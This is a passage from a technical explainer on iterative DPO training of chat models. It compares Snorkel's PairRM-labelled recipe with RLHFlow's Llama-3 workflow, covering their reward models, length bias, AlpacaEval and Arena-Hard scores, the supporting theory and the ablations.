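Snorkel also took its prompts from UltraFeedback, so PairRM had probably been trained on GPT-4's ratings of other answers to many of the same prompts. Snorkel was right that it used no outside model's answers, but GPT-4's ratings still influenced the chat model through PairRM. A version of GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval 2.0, so part of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's preferences more closely. Running the loop with a ranker trained only on human choices would test this, but Snorkel reported no such run.

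PairRM is accurate for its size. According to the LLM-Blender team, its verdicts on MT-Bench answers matched human verdicts 59% of the time, compared with 63.9% for GPT-4, 56% for UltraRM-13B and 34.3% for random guessing. On a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, PairRM scored 84.6% and GPT-4 88.7%. However, PairRM's verdicts still differed from human ones in about four out of ten MT-Bench comparisons, so many pairs in a dataset like Snorkel's may be mislabeled.

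### Training settings and missing details

Snorkel published the model's weights, the preference pairs and some training logs, but no training script. The training settings are in a binary file in the model repository, which developers need the right software to read. The repository has only one such file, although the recipe involved three training runs.

The reference to Zephyr narrows down the settings but doesn't determine them, because Hugging Face has published two versions of that recipe. The first uses $\beta = 0.1$ and three passes over the data, and the later one uses $\beta = 0.01$ and a single pass. An outside run in the Zephyr style, *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, used batches of 128 pairs and one pass, with a learning rate that rose to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ over the first 10% of steps and then fell along a cosine curve. With those settings, a round on 20,000 pairs would take about 156 updates.

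In a thread on the model's page, a user named Oliver2019 asked Snorkel to share its fine-tuning script for use with another dataset (*This model is great, is there a fine-tuning script for this model?*). Snorkel instead recommended two general-purpose tools, axolotl and Unsloth.

In the model card, Snorkel promised "more detailed results and findings in the coming weeks" on its blog. On April 9, 2024, it published a longer post, *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)*, by Hoang Tran, one of the three people credited with the model. The post explains the team's reasoning but omits the scores for individual rounds, the sampling temperature and the DPO settings, which Snorkel does not appear to have published elsewhere. Without scores after rounds one and two, we can't tell from Snorkel's results whether three rounds were better than one.

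The pairs seem hard to learn from, judging by the training log for *zephyr-7b-dpo-lora-pairrm*. Its developer trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with LoRA, which needs less computing power because it updates only a small set of added weights. After one pass through the data, the loss on held-out pairs fell only from 0.693 to 0.676, and the model ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one in 57% of them.

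The rewards and probabilities in the log imply $\beta = 0.01$. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became far less likely, with their average log-probabilities falling by about 99 and 106 respectively. Snorkel's own runs may have fitted the pairs better, since they probably updated all the weights.

### The reported scores

In January 2024, Snorkel reported these raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

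| Model | Answers sampled per test prompt | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 1 | 14.72% |
| After three rounds of DPO | 1 | 30.22% |
| After three rounds, with best-of-16 | 16 | 34.86% |

Training roughly doubled the win rate. The gain of 15.5 points is far larger than the benchmark's margin of error of about three points.

For the 34.86% score, the trained model generated 16 answers to each test prompt and PairRM picked the one to submit. The same weights scored 30.22% with one answer per prompt, so this selection added 4.6 points. Someone who downloads the model would have to generate 16 answers per question and rank them to match the higher score. Ranking them takes 240 comparisons with MaxLogits or 15 with the faster method.

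Comparing the trained model's best-of-16 score of 34.86% with the base model's 14.72% mixes the effect of training with the effect of having PairRM choose among 16 answers. A fairer comparison would also give the base model 16 attempts, but Snorkel did not report that score. PairRM both labeled the training pairs and chose the test answers, so any bias it has could affect the best-of-16 score twice.

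### Third, second or top?

Snorkel described the model's rank in three ways. The model card puts the 30.22% entry third and the best-of-16 entry second. The January announcement mentions only second place. The April post opens by saying Snorkel had "placed a model at the top", but later calls the model second only to GPT-4.

These claims are compatible because the order in January was probably GPT-4 Preview, then Snorkel with best-of-16, then Snorkel with single answers. GPT-4 Preview, which the card calls gpt-4-turbo, is the baseline, so its own score is 50% by construction. *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024) includes a May 2024 copy of the leaderboard that lists it at 50.0%. If that order is right, "top" is accurate only for the best-of-16 version, and only if the baseline is excluded. The card's narrower claim for the plain model was that it had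 the highest score of any model with an open-source base.

### Why DPO, and why a separate ranker?

Tran gives two reasons for choosing DPO over reinforcement learning with PPO. The first is that DPO is more stable. In the team's earlier RLHF experiments, the loss sometimes exploded and the model became repetitive. The second is that DPO needs less computation, which made experiments faster and cheaper. Both reasons fit what other open projects found, but Snorkel published no comparison of the two methods on this task.

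Tran also argues that sampling from the model allows for behavior that nobody wrote into the data. If the model generates an answer that includes "thank you" and the ranker ranks that answer highly, training can reinforce the habit. The post contrasts this with original DPO, which it wrongly describes as relying on human-written text. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference model generates both answers. Snorkel added new sampling after each update.

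Snorkel used an outside ranker, while the model in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, a paper released days earlier by researchers at Meta and New York University, judged its own answers. Snorkel AI accepted that self-judging might work for general-purpose chat, but said that most business uses need a reward model built with subject-matter experts. A bank's chatbot, for instance, must never give anything resembling personal financial advice, and the bank's own staff know best what counts as such advice. Snorkel also argued that building a model to rank long answers is easier than writing a large set of good ones by hand.

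This was also a commercial argument, since Snorkel's software helps customers build such reward models. The experiment didn't test the argument, because Snorkel used PairRM, a general-purpose ranker, unchanged and did not compare it with self-judging on the same prompts.

### Snorkel's warning about length

The January model card said that the AlpacaEval judge favors longer answers, that PairRM might do so too, and that the model's longer answers could have contributed to its rank. By April, Tran was stating PairRM's length bias as a fact. *S-SPPO* (2026), which still uses Snorkel's model as a baseline, lists average answer lengths of 1,676 characters for the base model and 2,736 for Snorkel's, which is 63% longer.

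PairRM may not have processed all of that extra text. Jiang's update to its model card gives a limit of 412 tokens per answer. At roughly four characters per token, 2,736 characters is about 680 tokens. If the answers to the training prompts grew by a similar amount, PairRM would have scored many of them in the last round on little more than their first half, whether the rest was useful or padding.

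Snorkel asked AlpacaEval's maintainers to adjust scores for length, and the new method lowered the model's best-of-16 result from 34.9% to 30.0%. By April 9, 2024, the model had dropped to 12th place. Snorkel attributed the drop partly to newer models but mostly to the scoring change.

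## What does the RLHFlow workflow do at each stage?

Snorkel released its model and preference pairs without a training script. Less than four months later, in May 2024, Dong and colleagues on the RLHFlow team published a recipe, with code, for turning Meta's Llama-3-8B base model into a chat model. They were encouraged by Snorkel's result, which suggested that even a reward model as small as PairRM can label pairs usefully if it was trained on varied data. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* later published their paper.

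The workflow consists of SFT, reward-model training and three rounds of DPO.

| Choice | RLHFlow's recipe |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3-8B after SFT on nine public datasets |
| Prompt set | 20,000 per round, 60,000 in total |
| Samples per prompt | 8 |
| Reward model | A Bradley-Terry model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| Pair selection | Highest reward against lowest |
| Reference model | The SFT model in every round |
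| Old pairs kept? | Yes, according to the published algorithm |
| Rounds of sampling | 3 |

### Supervised fine-tuning

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the base model themselves instead of starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version, so that others could repeat every step. They combined nine public datasets. ShareGPT contains people's conversations with ChatGPT, MathInstruct and Orca-Math cover mathematics, and Magicoder-Evol-Instruct covers code. The other five are Evol-Instruct, SlimOrca, GPT4-LLM, GPTeacher and UltraInteract.

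The team trained the model for one pass through the data in batches of 32, with a peak learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. They packed several short examples into each block of 8,192 tokens to avoid wasting computation. The resulting SFT model generates the first round's answers, and a frozen copy serves as the reference model in all three rounds.

### The preference data

The reward model was trained on ten public preference datasets. The table lists six of them, which differ in subject and in who supplied the labels.

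| Dataset | Content | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64,000 varied prompts with four answers each | GPT-4 |
| CodeUltraFeedback | Coding requests | GPT-3.5 |
| UltraInteract | Reasoning problems solved in several steps | Whether the steps are correct |
| Capybara | Dialogues with several turns | GPT-4 |
| Orca | Prompts from the OpenOrca dataset | GPT-4 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | More than 30,000 comparisons for helpfulness and safety | Human experts |

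The mixture also includes Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue and SHP, which derives preferences from votes on Reddit.

When a prompt had several answers, Dong and colleagues used every possible pair except ties. UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, which make six pairs, so it alone could contribute up to 384,000 pairs. They then removed low-quality samples, conversations with empty turns, and pairs whose labels contradicted other information in the dataset. Where a dataset scored each answer, they also dropped pairs with nearly equal scores, because such labels are often noise. The filtering removed about 10% of the data.

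RLHFlow's *RM-Bradley-Terry* collection lists the finished reward model next to a dataset of 700,000 pairs, which is probably this mixture or a similar one. If so, up to about half of the pairs may come from UltraFeedback. Like PairRM, RLHFlow's reward model was therefore trained partly on judgments from GPT-4, which is also the judge for the chat benchmarks.

### Two kinds of reward model

The team trained two reward models on this mixture. Both started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only suitable checkpoint available early in the project, so the recipe depends on Meta's chat model. Anyone can download that model's weights, but Meta did not publish the preference data used to train it. "Open data only" therefore describes RLHFlow's own training, not Meta's earlier training of the checkpoint.

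The Bradley-Terry model reads a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. To build it, Dong and colleagues replaced the last layer of the language model with one that computes a score, then minimized

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all pairs. This is the DPO loss with explicit rewards in place of the log-ratios. Training took one pass, with batches of 512 pairs and a peak learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$.

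The pairwise preference model keeps the language model's normal output. It reads the prompt and both answers, labeled A and B, and predicts the letter of the better one. If it gives the letter A a probability of $p_A$ and the letter B a probability of $p_B$, its estimate that A is better is

$$\frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

For example, if $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.2$, the estimate is 75%. The team shuffled the order of the answers in the training data so the model would not learn to favor one position. They again trained for one pass over the data, with a batch size of 128 and a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

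Dong and colleagues compared the two on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. Random guessing would score about 50%.

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to judge | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 96.4 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 62.4 |
| RLHFlow's Bradley-Terry model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
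| RLHFlow's pairwise model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

Training clearly helped, since the same Llama model did much worse when it was only prompted to judge. Both new models also beat UltraRM-13B by a wide margin on safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues credit the extra data in those areas and the stronger base model. UltraRM-13B builds on Llama 2, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the base model.

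The overall scores are closer. In a leaderboard copy from about May 2024 in *RLHF Reward Modeling*, the project's code repository for this stage, the Bradley-Terry model scored 83.6 and the pairwise model 85.7. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted as a judge, scored 84.3. These averages also include older test sets at half weight, on which RLHFlow's two models scored almost the same. Neither model is reliable on difficult chat questions, where each picks the worse answer about a third of the time.

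### Why the Bradley-Terry model ranked the answers

Dong and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to rank answers, although its error rate on reasoning was 13.6% against 5.3% for the pairwise model.

One reason was that scoring answers individually takes less compute than comparing them in pairs. Ranking eight answers takes eight scores, or 160,000 for a round of 20,000 prompts. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 56 comparisons per prompt, or 1.12 million per round, and each comparison involves processing two answers. A knockout format could find the best and worst answers in ten comparisons, but only if the model's comparisons are consistent with each other.

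In early experiments, the chat model's answers grew much longer over successive rounds. Developers can counteract this more easily when each answer gets its own score than when answers are only compared in pairs, because they can subtract a small amount from the score for every character.

The team also judged the Bradley-Terry model good enough, since it performed about as well as the pairwise model outside reasoning. They left a fuller comparison for later, so this work doesn't show whether pairwise ranking would have produced a better chat model. A difference is most likely in mathematics and code, where the Bradley-Terry model probably mislabeled more pairs.

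### How strongly the reward depends on length

To measure length bias, Dong and colleagues sampled 2,000 prompts, had the SFT model answer each one eight times, and calculated the correlation between reward and length for each prompt. The correlation averaged 0.06 for RLHFlow's Bradley-Terry model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B, which Xiong and colleagues had suspected of favoring long answers in their own experiment. Part of the improvement may come from the Capybara, OpenOrca and UltraInteract datasets, where the preferred answers tend to be shorter than the rejected ones.

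Choosing the highest- and lowest-reward answers magnifies even a 0.06 correlation between reward and length. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of eight answers is on average about 2.85 standard deviations above the worst. If length also rises linearly with reward, the chosen answer will on average be longer than the rejected one by about 0.17 standard deviations of length, compared with 0.54 for UltraRM-13B. For a prompt whose answer lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, those gaps are 17 and 54 tokens. Either gap is in the same direction across prompts, so DPO can learn from it.

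The measurement also covers only answers from the SFT model, so the correlation could differ for the longer, more heavily formatted answers of later rounds. The final model wrote much longer answers than the SFT model, and the team tested a length penalty in response.

### The three rounds

The prompts came from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, OpenOrca, UltraInteract, Capybara and DIBT-10K. According to RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* collection on Hugging Face, the full set has 179,000 prompts, and the published run used 60,000 of them. UltraFeedback, UltraInteract, Capybara and OpenOrca also supplied training data for the reward model. So the reward model often scored new answers to prompts it had already trained on, which probably made its labels more accurate than they would have been on unfamiliar prompts.

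Each round had four steps.

1. The current model wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, with a limit of 2,048 tokens per answer. It wrote four at a temperature of 1.0 and four at 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and lower values favor the most probable words.
2. The Bradley-Terry model scored all 160,000 answers.
3. The highest-scored answer to each prompt became the chosen one and the lowest-scored became the rejected one. If they were identical, the team dropped the pair.
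4. DPO trained the model on the pairs.

Dong and colleagues give the number of samples as eight in their algorithm and their settings, although one passage mentions 16 responses per prompt.

The DPO stage used a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, batches of 128 pairs and two passes through the data. The learning rate rose over the first 3% of steps to a peak of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, one-fortieth of the SFT rate, and then fell on a cosine schedule.

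The SFT model stayed the reference throughout, so the KL penalty applied to the total drift over all three rounds. Snorkel instead used the previous round's model as its reference, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

Xiong and colleagues had restarted training from the SFT model's weights in each round. Dong and colleagues instead continued from the latest checkpoint, saw no loss in quality, and reported saving half the training time.

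That saving depends on whether each round reuses the old pairs. According to the published algorithm, each round trains on the pairs from all rounds so far. Three rounds would then process 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 per pass, and continuing from the last checkpoint would save nothing over starting afresh. If each round instead trained only on its new pairs, the total would be 60,000, or half as many. Dong and colleagues remark that their shortcut uses the same data in a different order, which fits this second reading. The whole run would take about 1,875 updates with pooled pairs and about 940 without. Someone repeating the recipe should therefore check the code before assuming that old pairs stay in the training set.

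At the end, the algorithm returns the checkpoint that performs best on a validation set. To choose the published model, the team also looked at human evaluations of answers to some randomly chosen prompts. The team rejected versions with higher chat scores because those versions did much worse on academic tests.

### One prompt through a round

Suppose a prompt in the second round asks how to get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt. The table gives invented lengths and rewards for the eight answers.

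| Answer | Temperature | Length in tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 210 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 340 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 95 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 260 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 230 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 250 | 1.9 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 225 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 240 | 1.7 |

The workflow uses answer 2 as the chosen answer and answer 3 as the rejected one, and discards the other six. Their rewards differ by 3.7, so under the Bradley-Terry model a judge would prefer answer 2 with probability $\sigma(3.7)$, or 97.6%. Sampling only at the lower temperature would have paired answer 6 with answer 5, with a reward gap of 0.4 and a preference probability of 60%. The higher temperature produces answers that differ more, including some bad ones.

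Now DPO compares the current model with the SFT model. The first round has already changed the weights, so the log-ratios don't start at zero. Suppose they are +1.5 for answer 2 and +0.5 for answer 3. The margin is $0.1 \times (1.5 - 0.5) = 0.1$ and the loss is 0.644. If training moves the log-ratios to +4 and −6, the margin rises to 1.0 and the loss falls to 0.313. If the reference were the previous round's model, as in Snorkel's recipe, both log-ratios would start the round at zero, and the loss would not include the earlier drift.

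In the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective, the margin would equal the reward gap of 3.7, so the log-ratios would differ by $3.7 / 0.1 = 37$. After training in this example, they differ by 10. The KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ would allow far more drift than that, so the model stays near its starting point in large part because the learning rate is small and the number of updates is limited.

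### The theory: a main agent and an enhancer

The workflow has a theoretical counterpart, which Xiong and colleagues developed and Dong and colleagues adapted. It addresses how to choose two answers worth comparing in each round. Two typical answers from the current model may differ so little that comparing them adds almost nothing to the data.

In the theory, two versions of the model generate the answers. The main agent, $\pi_t^1$, maximizes the KL-regularized objective, using a reward estimated from the comparisons collected before round $t$.

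The enhancer, $\pi_t^2$, generates the second answer to make the comparison informative, so its answers don't need to be good.

Informative needs a definition. The theory assumes that the true reward is linear, meaning that one can describe each answer by a list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$, and get its reward as a weighted sum of them. The weights are unknown, and comparisons gradually reveal them. A matrix $\Sigma_t$ records which feature differences the earlier comparisons covered:

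$$\Sigma_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s<t} \mathbb{E}\big[\delta_s \delta_s^{\top}\big], \qquad \delta_s = \phi(x,y_s^1) - \phi(x,y_s^2)$$

Here $y_s^1$ and $y_s^2$ are the two answers in a comparison from round $s$, and the small term $\lambda I$ makes it possible to invert the matrix. The uncertainty between two models is then

$$\Gamma_t(\pi^1,\pi^2) = c\,\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}\Delta}, \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^1}\big[\phi(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^2}\big[\phi(x,y)\big]$$

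where $c$ is a constant.

Suppose there are two features, politeness and detail, and past pairs differed mostly in politeness, so that $\Sigma_t$ is diagonal, with entries of 100 for politeness and 4 for detail. With $c = 1$, the uncertainty is $\sqrt{1/100} = 0.1$ for two models that differ by one unit of politeness and $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ for two that differ by one unit of detail. The enhancer should therefore vary the level of detail, because the existing comparisons contain less information about it.

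Without a limit, it could gain uncertainty by writing nonsense. The theory allows only those enhancers for which

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t^2 \,\|\, \pi_t^1\big) \le \Gamma_t\big(\pi_t^1,\pi_t^2\big)$$

on average over prompts. The left side is the cost of moving away from the main agent, and the right side is the information gained. Among the models that satisfy this condition, the enhancer is the one with the greatest uncertainty.

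Xiong and colleagues also analyze a simpler version for teams that already have a broad preference dataset. In this version, the reference model can write the second answer, and deliberate exploration is unnecessary. RLHFlow's loop began with no preference pairs, so the version with an enhancer applies.

### What the theorem promises

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a model minus its KL penalty, and let $\pi^*$ be the model that maximizes it. Choose a tolerance $\epsilon$. The informal theorem of Dong and colleagues states that if each round collects about $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons, then with high probability the loop needs at most about $d$ rounds before one of them, round $t_0$, produces a main agent with

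$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{t_0}^1) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{t_0}^1)\big] \lesssim \epsilon$$

"About" hides logarithmic factors. For rewards that aren't linear, a more general measure of complexity replaces $d$.

The loop finds a model that is almost as good as the best possible one and close to it in behavior. The initial dataset doesn't have to contain the best answers, because the enhancer searches for answers the data lacks. The number of comparisons needed depends on how complicated the reward is, not on the size of the chat model, which is the theoretical case for learning a reward separately. Higher accuracy takes many more comparisons, since halving $\epsilon$ quadruples the number needed per round. The theorem doesn't specify which round produces the good model, and it may not be the last, so the algorithm ends with a validation step.

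The full statement by Xiong and colleagues includes another factor, $1/\gamma^2$, with

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{-B} + e^{B}}$$

where $B$ is an upper limit on the size of the reward. The factor is about 26 for $B = 1$ but about 22,600 for $B = 5$. When one answer is far better than the other, it wins nearly every time, and another win reveals little about how large the gap is.

### Where practice departs from the theory

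RLHFlow approximates the main agent by running DPO on the collected pairs, which is the closest match between theory and practice. The enhancer is harder to approximate because $\Gamma_t$ has no computable formula for a neural network. One known method is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree, but RLHFlow labeled its pairs with only one.

Dong and colleagues reasoned that the enhancer should differ as much as possible from the main agent without moving far from it. Claude's developers had used checkpoints from different points in training to get such variants, and Llama 2's developers had changed the sampling temperature. RLHFlow sampled at two temperatures and selected answers by reward, treating the best of eight as one model's answer and the worst of eight as the other's.

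This tends to produce answers with different features, which makes $\Delta$ large. But the rule doesn't depend on $\Sigma_t$, so what earlier pairs have already covered doesn't affect its choices. It would pick the same extremes in round three even if the previous 40,000 pairs had all differed in the same way. It also favors the pairs that the reward model ranks with the most confidence, such as the 97.6% pair in the coffee-stain example. Dropping identical answers is the only step that responds to uncertainty, and it removes just the trivial cases. Dong and colleagues write that their choice has the same guarantee as the theorem. That would follow if they selected the two models by maximizing $\Gamma_t$, but they select by reward instead and don't prove that the guarantee carries over.

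RLHFlow also labels pairs differently from the theory. In the theory, the preferred answer varies at random, so an answer with a 60% chance of being preferred is still labeled as rejected 40% of the time. RLHFlow always marks the higher-scored answer as chosen. Because the label never reverses, DPO can keep lowering its loss on a pair by widening the margin between the two answers indefinitely.

RLHFlow departs further from the theorem in the source of its feedback. The theorem assumes that every new comparison reflects the true preferences the model should satisfy, but RLHFlow's comparisons all come from a reward model that stays fixed after training. Even a perfect run of the loop would therefore approach the model that scores best under that reward model, including any errors in its scoring. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the risk with a known pattern in which the learned reward and the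 true reward rise together at first, then diverge as the chat model's answers move away from the reward model's training data.

An argument from the same paper suggests why repeating the loop can help even though the reward model learns nothing new. Suppose one tries to reach the ideal model in a single step, by sampling from the SFT model and accepting answers in proportion to how much the ideal model favors them. If the best answer's reward exceeds the typical one by 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the acceptance rate is $e^{-10}$, or about one answer in 22,000. Using 11 smaller steps instead raises the rate to about 40% at each step. RLHFlow doesn't sample in exactly this way, but similarly, eight samples from the SFT model will rarely include an excellent answer, but eight from a model that has already improved may well do so.

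RLHFlow also used far fewer comparisons and rounds than the theorem calls for. Its Bradley-Terry model computes its score as a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers from the underlying Llama model. If these are the features, $\epsilon = 0.1$, and all other factors are ignored, the theorem calls for roughly 410,000 comparisons per round and more than 4,000 rounds. RLHFlow used 20,000 comparisons per round and three rounds. Worst-case guarantees are often far more demanding than practice requires, so three rounds may still be enough, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

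### What the team released

RLHFlow published enough for outsiders to rerun most of the workflow:

- code for SFT, reward modeling, answer generation, scoring and DPO, with a script that runs the loop automatically;
- the collection of 179,000 prompts and the 20,000-prompt sets for the three rounds, followed in June 2024 by sets for six more;
- both reward models;
- the SFT model and the final chat model, which Salesforce also released in versions under its own name.

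A small lab can run the reward-modeling stage. According to the *RLHF Reward Modeling* repository, four A40 GPUs with 48 GB of memory each are enough to train a reward model on Gemma-7B, which is about the same size as Llama-3-8B.

The Hugging Face collection doesn't include the preference pairs from the three rounds, whereas Snorkel published the pairs for its own model. The collection's SFT dataset is a version of OpenHermes-2.5, which isn't on the team's list of nine datasets, although RLHFlow released an updated SFT dataset later in 2024. The example commands in the main code repository, RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* (2024), generate four answers per prompt at a temperature of 1.0, so running them unchanged doesn't reproduce the published recipe.

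By October 2024, that repository also listed a second series of models, starting from an SFT model trained for two passes through its data instead of one. This series includes a checkpoint from each of the three rounds. The repository lists only the SFT model and the final model for the May 2024 series, so outsiders can follow progress from round to round only in the second series.

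## What did the RLHFlow models gain, and what did the ablations show?

Dong and colleagues tested three versions of their model on the chat benchmarks: the SFT model, a version trained with offline DPO, and the final model after three rounds. The table compares them with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta built from the same base model with rejection sampling (fine-tuning on the best of several sampled answers), DPO and PPO. All the scores date from 2024.

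| Model | LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow, SFT only | 10.2% | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| RLHFlow, offline DPO | 22.5% | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 31.3% (first reported as 37.2%) | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 8.16 | 20.6 |

Offline DPO alone more than doubled the AlpacaEval score, quadrupled the Arena-Hard score and brought the model level with Meta's. The iterative model gained another 8.8 points on AlpacaEval and 6.7 on Arena-Hard. Each of those scores has a margin of error of roughly two or three points, so chance is unlikely to explain either gap. The 0.29-point difference on MT-Bench would be weak evidence by itself.

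The iterative 8B model also beat Tulu-2-DPO-70B, which is almost nine times its size, on all three benchmarks. It scored about a point higher than GPT-4's June 2023 version on AlpacaEval (31.3% against 30.2%) but well below it on Arena-Hard (29.1 against 37.9) and MT-Bench (8.46 against 9.18). Its strong performance on AlpacaEval's simpler prompts evidently didn't carry over to harder requests.

### Why AlpacaEval has two scores for one model

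The iterative model's LC win rate was 37.2% in the first version of the paper, from May 2024, but is 31.3% in the version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The two figures come from different judge settings. Dong and colleagues explain that the higher one, which corresponds to a raw win rate of 45.4%, came from the `alpaca_eval_gpt4_turbo_fn` configuration. It counts each verdict as a plain win or loss, whereas AlpacaEval 2.0's standard configuration uses the judge's token probabilities.

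They add that the first configuration agrees better with human evaluation, which is probably right. According to the *AlpacaEval* documentation, that configuration agrees with the majority of human annotators 68.1% of the time. The standard judge appears to do so 65.7% of the time, although that row of the table is labeled with another judge's name. But this doesn't make 37.2% the better score to quote, because the other models' scores listed alongside it almost certainly came from the standard judge. At 37.2%, the 8B model seemed to beat Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 34.4%, but at 31.3% it falls below it.

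The SFT and offline DPO scores are the same in both versions. If they came from the standard judge, the early table overstated iterative DPO's advantage over offline DPO, giving 14.7 points instead of 8.8. The mistake would have been easy to make, because the main text of AlpacaEval's documentation names the probability-based judge as the default, while the command-line help further down still lists the other judge.

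### What the offline baseline can show

For the offline run, Dong and colleagues used Nectar, a public dataset in which GPT-4 ranked several models' answers to each prompt. This run had the same batch size and peak learning rate as the iterative run but differed from it in most other ways.

| | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | From Nectar | 60,000 from six other collections |
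| Answers | From other models | From the model in training |
| Labels | GPT-4's rankings | RLHFlow's reward model |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 2 per round |
| Rounds of sampling | 0 | 3 |

This is a reasonable comparison for a developer choosing between the two recipes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the rounds, because the prompts, labels and amount of training also changed. Much of the 8.8-point gain could come from a better prompt set or the second pass.

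A closer control would use the SFT model to sample eight answers to each of the 60,000 prompts before any DPO training, label them with the same reward model, and train for the same number of updates. Any remaining advantage of three rounds would come from sampling new answers from the updated model. Dong and colleagues don't report such a run. They plot performance by round in an appendix, but each round also added 20,000 new prompts, so even steady improvement could reflect more data instead of newer answers.

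### Did the model get worse at anything?

Preference training can make a model worse at reasoning or factual questions, an effect known as the alignment tax. Dong and colleagues checked for it with six academic tests and reported no significant regression from the SFT model. The tests were GSM8K (school math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects), ARC (science questions), HumanEval and MBPP (programming), and TruthfulQA (questions that many people answer with a common misconception).

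| Test | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO | Change from SFT to iterative | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 | +6.5 | 79.6 |
| MMLU | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 | +0.6 | 66.0 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 | −0.6 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 | +7.0 | 43.9 |
| ARC | 61.4 | 65.2 | 64.3 | +2.9 | 59.5 |
| MBPP | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 | −1.5 | 61.1 |

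The results on individual tasks support the claim. The two declines, both in programming, are small. The 0.6-point drop on HumanEval is one problem out of 164. MBPP has a few hundred problems, so its 1.5-point drop could easily be noise. The gains on GSM8K and TruthfulQA are too large to be noise.

Dong and colleagues don't think the model learned new mathematics from 60,000 prompts, a tiny amount of data next to pretraining and SFT. They believe it already had the ability and iterative DPO helped it use what it knew. The offline DPO results support the idea that the ability was already there, but they suggest that the iterative rounds added little, since offline DPO produced nearly the same improvements. The iterative model is ahead of the offline one on four tests and behind on two, never by more than 1.4 points. The SFT model was already 9.5 points ahead of Meta's model on TruthfulQA,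 so the iterative model's large lead there also began before DPO.

Dong and colleagues list calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right, among the abilities that preference training tends to harm. None of the six tests measures it, so whether training harmed the RLHFlow models' calibration remains an open question.

### What changed in the answers

The paper's appendix prints some answers from the offline and iterative models side by side. Asked what gremolata is, the offline model describes the Italian garnish in one paragraph, while the iterative model gives a numbered list of ingredients, followed by optional additions and rough proportions. Asked for beginners' exercises, the offline model lists ten with a short phrase on each, while the iterative model lists eight in bold, with instructions and how many repetitions to do.

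Dong and colleagues consider this formatting and detail a key factor in the higher win rates. Some of the detail is useful, such as the proportions for someone who wants to make gremolata. But the examples also show that better content is hard to separate from presentation that the judge scores highly. Neither the LC win rate nor Arena-Hard v0.1 corrects for formatting.

### The length penalty

To counter the growth in answer length, Dong and colleagues trained a second model, which they call "concise", with an adjusted reward:

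$$\tilde r(x,a) = \hat r(x,a) - \lambda |a|, \qquad \lambda = 0.001$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score for answer $a$ and $|a|$ is the answer's length in characters. An extra 1,000 characters therefore lowers the reward by one point. To offset that, the longer answer needs a score before the penalty that implies a 73% chance of beating the shorter one under the Bradley-Terry model.

The penalty applies when the workflow picks the pairs and doesn't change the DPO loss. Suppose one answer has 1,600 characters and a reward of 2.0, and another has 1,000 characters and a reward of 1.6. After the penalty they score 0.4 and 0.6, so the shorter answer ranks higher. When the rewards are far apart, the penalty doesn't change which pair is picked. In the earlier coffee-stain example, at about four characters per token, the gap between the best and worst answers would shrink from 3.7 to about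 2.7, but DPO would still train on the same pair.

The table compares the main model, the concise model and a third that Dong and colleagues trained with a different reward model, UltraRM-13B. Only the concise model had the penalty. The lengths are averages over the Arena-Hard answers, presumably in tokens.

| | Main model | Concise model | Trained with UltraRM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | 31.2% | 38.1% | 20.7% |
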